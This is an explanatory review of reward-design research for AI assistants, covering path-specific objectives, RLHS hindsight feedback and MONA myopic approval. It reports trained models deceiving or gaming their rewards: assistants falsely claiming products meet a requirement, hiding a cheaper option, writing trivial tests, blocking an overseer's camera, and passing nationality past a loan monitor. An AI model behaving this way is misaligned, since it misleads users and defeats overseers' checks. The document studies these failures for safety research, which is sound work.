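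Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. We would expect this pattern if such training causes manipulation, but it doesn't establish the cause, because those platforms may also attract more vulnerable users or have weaker safety training.

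A direct test would randomly assign participants to assistants that differ only in their training reward, then check the participants' beliefs and decisions some time after the conversation. Ratings collected during the chat aren't enough to detect manipulation, because a manipulated user may be very satisfied.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

A designer can try to remove the agent's reason to change the user's preferences, instead of deciding which preferences are best. Farquhar and colleagues propose doing this with a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores those along others.

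The designer first labels part of the situation as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. In this case, that is the user's preferences, Z. The designer also chooses a default action, ā, such as recommending articles at random. An ordinary objective scores action a by

U(a, Z(a))

where Z(a) is how the user's preferences develop after that action. The path-specific objective instead uses

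U(a, Z(ā))

so it still counts what the action does, but takes the user's preferences from a world where the agent had taken the default action. The agent can't raise this score by changing the user's preferences, so it has no control incentive towards them.

Suppose a news app recommends one article a day for three days. A reader has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening article and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry political one. Reading about politics on the first day would raise the chance of clicking on a political article to 90% from then on. After the first day, the app always recommends whatever the reader is most likely to click on. The default action leaves the reader's tastes as they are.

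| First article | Ordinary score (expected clicks) | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1 | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
| Gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The ordinary objective favours politics because politics makes the reader easier to please later, while the path-specific objective favours gardening, which the reader actually wants.

The app can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause. If an election makes the reader interested in politics, the next calculation starts from those new tastes, and the app can recommend political articles. The same is true if the app changes someone's tastes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that could reach an ice cream sooner by pushing a person off a path into a river. It won't push the person on purpose, but if it pushes them by mistake, it will use the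 clear path.

They tested path-specific scoring in the simulated content recommender from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific scoring slowed the change in their preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving each recommender between groups of users, slowed the change at first but eventually led to more of it.

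Path-specific scoring didn't completely stop people's preferences from changing. Even random recommendations shifted them, and accurate recommendations shifted them faster because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

### What path-specific scoring would cost a dialogue assistant

Experiments on real people can't measure most path-specific effects, because a person can't respond to one message while their preferences develop as if they had received another. A simulator can calculate these effects, so the method seems well suited to lookahead rewards. The trainer would simulate the default reply, record how the user's preferences develop, and impose those preferences on the rollouts for every other reply.

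But this requires a simulator that stores preferences separately from everything else, and a language model playing a user doesn't. The trainer could write fixed preferences into the model's instructions, but the assistant's persuasive message would still be part of its input and might affect its responses.

The designer must also decide what to protect from the agent's influence, which is partly a moral decision. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but allow the agent to influence their loyalty to the service, since a recommender can earn loyalty by being useful. A tutoring company might object to protecting preferences, because its tutors would get no credit for making a pupil enjoy mathematics.

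Beliefs are even harder to handle. In the restaurant example, the warning helps only by changing what the user believes about the risk. If the trainer holds that belief fixed, the simulated user invests the money regardless, and the warning gets no more reward than praise would. Holding beliefs fixed would therefore remove one of the main reasons for using a lookahead reward. A clarifying question would still get most of its reward, since it helps mainly by changing what the assistant knows.

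If the designer protects preferences but not beliefs, an honest warning gets credit again, but so does an invented one that leads to the same decision. The scorer would need to check separately whether the assistant's claims were true and whether it left out anything important.

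## Should foresight come from simulated outcomes or from an overseer's forecast?

A lookahead reward scores an action by its simulated outcomes. A developer could instead ask an overseer, either a person or a trusted model, how useful the action is likely to be. The overseer's answer is foresight feedback, meaning a rating based on what the evaluator expects to happen. Hindsight feedback is a rating given after the evaluator sees a real or simulated outcome.

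Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether simulated outcomes or an overseer's forecast is the safer source of reward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues) argues for having evaluators judge an action in hindsight, after seeing its simulated outcomes, because an AI system can talk them into expecting too much. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues) favors the overseer's forecast, because rewarding outcomes can teach an agent plans that nobody understands.

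### How advice can inflate its own rating

Ordinary chatbot ratings are often foresight feedback, even if nobody intended it. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat hasn't used the product yet, so the rating depends on what the customer expects from it. The assistant has just shaped those expectations.

RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Liang and colleagues compare two ways to value a conversation:

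Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs, P(s | w)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, s is the facts (such as what a product can do), and w is the world model's internal state. U(s, z) is how well things turn out for the user if the facts are s and the user acts on z.

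The user's state of mind affects the foresight value in two ways, by determining what the user does and what the user expects to result. It affects the hindsight value only through what the user does, so misleading the user about the facts doesn't directly raise that value.

Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution. An expensive set certainly has it, and buying that set is worth 0.7. A cheap set has a 20% chance of having 8K, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant claims that the cheap set has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure that it does.

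| What the assistant says about the cheap set | What the customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its resolution is unknown | The expensive set | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It has 8K | The cheap set | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Foresight feedback rewards the false claim, while hindsight feedback punishes it. The world model doesn't need to be very accurate, because honesty earns the higher hindsight value unless the model assigns more than an 85% probability to the cheap set having 8K.

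But the method works only if the simulated facts don't depend on what the AI said. If the world model's prompt includes the conversation and the AI's claim raises the model's estimate to 95%, the lie scores 0.9 again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

They argue that the AI then has no incentive to distort the world model's beliefs, even if some of those beliefs are wrong. That seems right, but the AI can still exploit existing errors, as it can with any frozen simulator. If the world model wrongly assumes that nearly all cheap TVs have 8K, training will teach the assistant to recommend cheap TVs.

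Liang and colleagues also calculated how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. What happens later can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. More hindsight therefore brings the evaluator closer to the right verdict, provided that the outcomes are real. Simulated outcomes become less reliable further ahead, and the formula doesn't account for that.

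### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants for an online shop. In each scenario, the shop has three versions of a product, such as a dishwasher or a laptop. The assistant sees a table of their prices and features, some marked as unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement but can't see the features.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model. The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and said which shop gave better service. With immediate feedback, the customer made this comparison right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer first learned whether the chosen products met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and trained on them with both DPO and PPO.

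A separate score measures the real benefit to the customer. Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

Training on immediate feedback produced assistants that customers liked but shouldn't have trusted. After PPO training on this feedback, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, much worse than if customers had bought nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own small model replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the world model.

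*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, looked more closely at the false claims by testing Llama-3-8B on the cheapest product in each scenario. Before training on immediate satisfaction, the model claimed that the product had the requested feature in 20.9% of cases where the table didn't specify it, and in 11.8% where the table showed it was missing. After training, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it hadn't become confused about the products, but its claims to customers matched those answers much less closely than before.

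Partial hindsight can miss the harm done by hiding a better option, though, because customers find out only about the product they bought. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, learned that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, and the assistant's omission cost the customer $180 without lowering the rating.

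Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the customer sees full information about every product, and it aligned ratings with utility. But their shop had only three products, and in more open settings nobody can list everything the user might have done instead.

### The study with 200 people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on people. They recruited 200 participants online and gave each a shopping scenario and one of the two assistants, with answers prepared in advance. Participants asked about the feature they needed or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

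| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

The first row is the most worrying for developers who rely on ratings collected during a chat. People rated the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, that first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

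This is good evidence that foresight feedback can go badly wrong, and that hindsight can fix it when the outcome is easy to establish. In this study the right answer was in a table, so nobody had to predict whether the customer would still be happy with the TV in three years, or whether they needed one. The study also used only ten scenarios, so it is better evidence about those than about shopping advice in general, and participants weren't spending their own money.

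*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for waiting to collect ratings, because people struggle to evaluate options before they experience the effects, and immediate ratings may miss how their judgement changes later. Real hindsight is slow to collect, which is the main reason to simulate it.

### Rewarding what an overseer expects to help

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worry instead that an overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan that scores well is brilliant or exploits a fault in the reward. When the AI program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In most real tasks the reward is imperfect, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a plan is good.

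They are most concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Each step may look harmless, and early steps can undermine the overseer's ability to judge later ones.

Reinforcement learning can give an agent foresight in two ways. Training can credit an action with rewards that come later, or an overseer can reward the action immediately for the benefits they expect. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only the second. It trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which is known as myopic optimisation. In situation s, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

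r(s, a) + expected later rewards

A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

The first term, r^I, is the instant reward for the step. The second, r^A, is the overseer's approval, meaning their estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer can ask the agent to explain itself, hold a debate or spend weeks on research, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

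An ordinary agent has control incentives towards all later situations and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has them only towards the immediate situation and that step's two rewards. Its objective excludes later rewards, so no chain of arrows leads through a later situation to anything the agent is trained to maximise.

The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. This is the problem RLHS is meant to solve.

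### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A judge model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program earned reward for passing the model's own tests.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did much better on tests it hadn't written.

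Both models got the same feedback. Suppose the judge gives varied and trivial tests the same grade, worth 0.09 after weighting, and the program then passes 60% of the varied tests or all the trivial ones. An ordinary agent gets 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for writing varied tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for writing trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. A MONA agent gets 0.09 for either set, because the program's success doesn't count toward the reward for writing tests.

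MONA's reward didn't favour varied tests. The model presumably kept writing them because it already tended to and training didn't discourage it. The set-up was slightly artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model to program badly so that it had room to improve.

The second experiment used the grid world with the camera, described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues produced the overseer's forecasts by calculating the value of each action for an agent that follows the intended strategy perfectly. Agents that optimised only one step ahead then learned the intended behaviour, while the more far-sighted agents blocked the camera.

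Another experiment added random errors to the forecasts. With poor forecasts, the agent had to optimise further ahead to complete the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good performance without any cheating. A separate test started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This shows that MONA removes the reward for cheating and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

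### When a frozen model supplied the foresight

A third task produced the result most relevant to lookahead rewards. A language model summarised a loan application and then decided, from its summary alone, whether to approve the loan. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. But the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.

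With ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality without setting off the monitor. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as it could without that information.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary was rewarded according to the result. Training was still myopic, since each summary earned only its own reward. But the trained model learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. This was multi-step reward hacking again, with the frozen model carrying out the second step.

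This set-up is effectively a lookahead reward, and the result confirms that an agent can still learn what works on a frozen model.

Farquhar and colleagues found signs that an ordinary agent learns both to exploit a frozen model and to coordinate with its later self. Early in ordinary training, the agent's summaries led to nearly as good results when a separate frozen model made the decision as when the agent made it. Later, the agent found a better strategy that required it to both write the summary and make the decision. A lookahead reward with a frozen continuation policy should discourage the later strategy but not the earlier one.

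### Why hindsight helped shoppers but not the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan result as a failure of hindsight feedback. They describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step problem. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to use foresight feedback and address single-step problems in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking an AI's work.

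The two experiments differ in what the AI's words could affect. In the shop, the assistant could influence which TV the customer bought, but not whether the TV had 8K. In the loan task, the frozen model read the summary and made the decision that determined the score. CollabLLM's simulated user also reads the assistant's replies, so a false claim can mislead it, as in the earlier example of the missing backup.

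This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated customer in RLHS also reads the assistant's advice and acts on it. The assistant's job is to persuade customers to buy the right TV. Influence over the frozen model was harmful because the scorer rewarded the wrong decisions. If the scorer had not rewarded using nationality, the model would have had no incentive to pass it on.

So the two methods protect against different faults.

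| Task | Fault | Feedback based on a forecast | Feedback based on an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice | The evaluator can't check the assistant's claims | Rewarded false claims | Mostly corrected them |
| Loan decisions | The scorer rewards the use of nationality | Gave no reason to use nationality | Rewarded using it |

Hindsight works well if you trust the scorer more than the overseer's expectations, and foresight works well in the opposite case.

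Neither comparison is entirely fair. In the shop, the foresight feedback came from the customer, who knew the least about the products, whereas an overseer in MONA could look up the specifications before approving the advice. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately made the scorer wrong, while the judge of the summaries checked for the exact thing the model wasn't supposed to use.

RLHS's condition is also hard to meet when an AI does more than give advice. If a coding agent edits a program, the edit affects whether the program works, so a world model that ignored the agent's output would be useless. The simulation has to include the agent's real effects but exclude its claims about them. That is manageable for code, because a developer can run it, but much harder for an email that both contains claims and changes what people do.

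### Six ways to produce the approval

No sharp line separates a forecast from a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce MONA's approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rejects good plans they don't understand |
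| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without reporting that it is undeserved |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the score | The agent may steer them into completing a reward hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Can reward any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

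They expect that the second option will often be the right one. Lookahead rewards belong near the bottom of the list. The online versions of CollabLLM fit the fifth description, since the model being trained writes the assistant's later turns. Zhang and colleagues' method is closer to the fourth, since a separate model continues the conversation.

The order is a reasoned guess, and Farquhar and colleagues leave testing it across realistic tasks to others. Even the fifth option has some advantage over ordinary training, because an agent gains nothing by exploiting features of the world that the simulator leaves out. A more accurate simulator would remove that protection. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight feedback to improve as world models do. Both could be right, since a better simulator makes it harder to succeed through false predictions but also makes it easier to learn manipulation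 that works in reality.

The third option shows that a forecast alone isn't enough. If traders in a prediction market bet on the score a loan summary will lead to, they may correctly predict a high one because they have noticed how the summary will affect the decision. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. To avoid this, the forecaster has to judge whether the action helps with the real task, and the overseer has to understand why.

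One of MONA's theorems shows that if the approval for each action equals the total reward an expert could expect to earn afterwards, a MONA agent that maximises its objective will earn at least as much as the expert. An error-free lookahead reward would produce the same scores from rollouts if the expert were the continuation policy and the scorer added up the later rewards. However, rollouts can give a high score to a plan that no person would have approved.

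### The costs of relying on a forecast

MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. It would not stop a chatbot from flattering a user, since flattery can earn approval immediately. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned a stored answer. This didn't increase its reward, but only because such programs were long and the reward penalised length.

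Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to evaluate and usually do less harm, so reducing the problem to single steps is progress. The designer can also make the steps smaller. But in dialogue, a natural step is a whole reply, and the shopping assistants could sell someone the wrong TV with one false sentence.

A commenter on the researchers' post about MONA raised the related objection that a computer-using agent rewarded only for actions that look good to its judges may learn actions that look good but accomplish nothing. The commenter and Farquhar and colleagues discussed an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, they can see the history at the next step and should approve going back. The resulting agent might sometimes click the wrong link but still be useful.

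The same reply recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This small amount of hindsight would catch many simple mistakes without rewarding the agent for the final outcome, so the two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments.

Another reply proposed that AI systems debate each step in front of a human judge, who would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one. It also pointed out that judging results instead has the same weakness, because an agent can mislead people about the result of a project that took weeks. That is probably easier than misleading them about a single step.

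A MONA agent will also usually earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary agent, because it doesn't optimise total reward. It would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's move 37, since nobody would have approved of it in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for systems whose reward hacking people can no longer detect.

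MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. A model might also pursue a long-term goal that it picked up elsewhere in training, even though MONA's reward gives it no reason to. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that longer optimisation horizons always lead to higher rewards, and they constructed a small counterexample. In it, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the first happens to take the path that is better in the long run.

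### Can a learned overseer forecast well enough?

MONA's results in the camera experiment relied on forecasts from an agent that already knew the right strategy. A real overseer, or a model trained to stand in for one, would know less. Heath (2026) took up this problem in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Heath first checked the published comparison using the data Farquhar and colleagues released. In a version with neural-network agents, the agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. This check confirms what the original data contain, but it isn't an independent rerun of the full experiment.

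Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. One simple model predicted the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the chance that it would lead to cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

The absence of cheating means little here, because an agent that nearly always fails has few opportunities to cheat. Heath also trained these agents for no more than 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. With more training, the agents might have learned the task or learned to cheat. Heath didn't test approval from simulated outcomes, so the lower half of the list of six is still untested in this environment.

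A developer might combine the two methods. A world model could give an overseer facts that the AI's words can't change, such as a TV's resolution, and the overseer could then judge whether the advice was honest and useful. The developer would train each reply on that judgement alone, not on whether the simulated customer ended up pleased. The overseer could use the facts to catch false claims, and could reject advice that led to a high score for a bad reason. Neither team tested this combination, and it would still depend on someone knowing which facts to look up.
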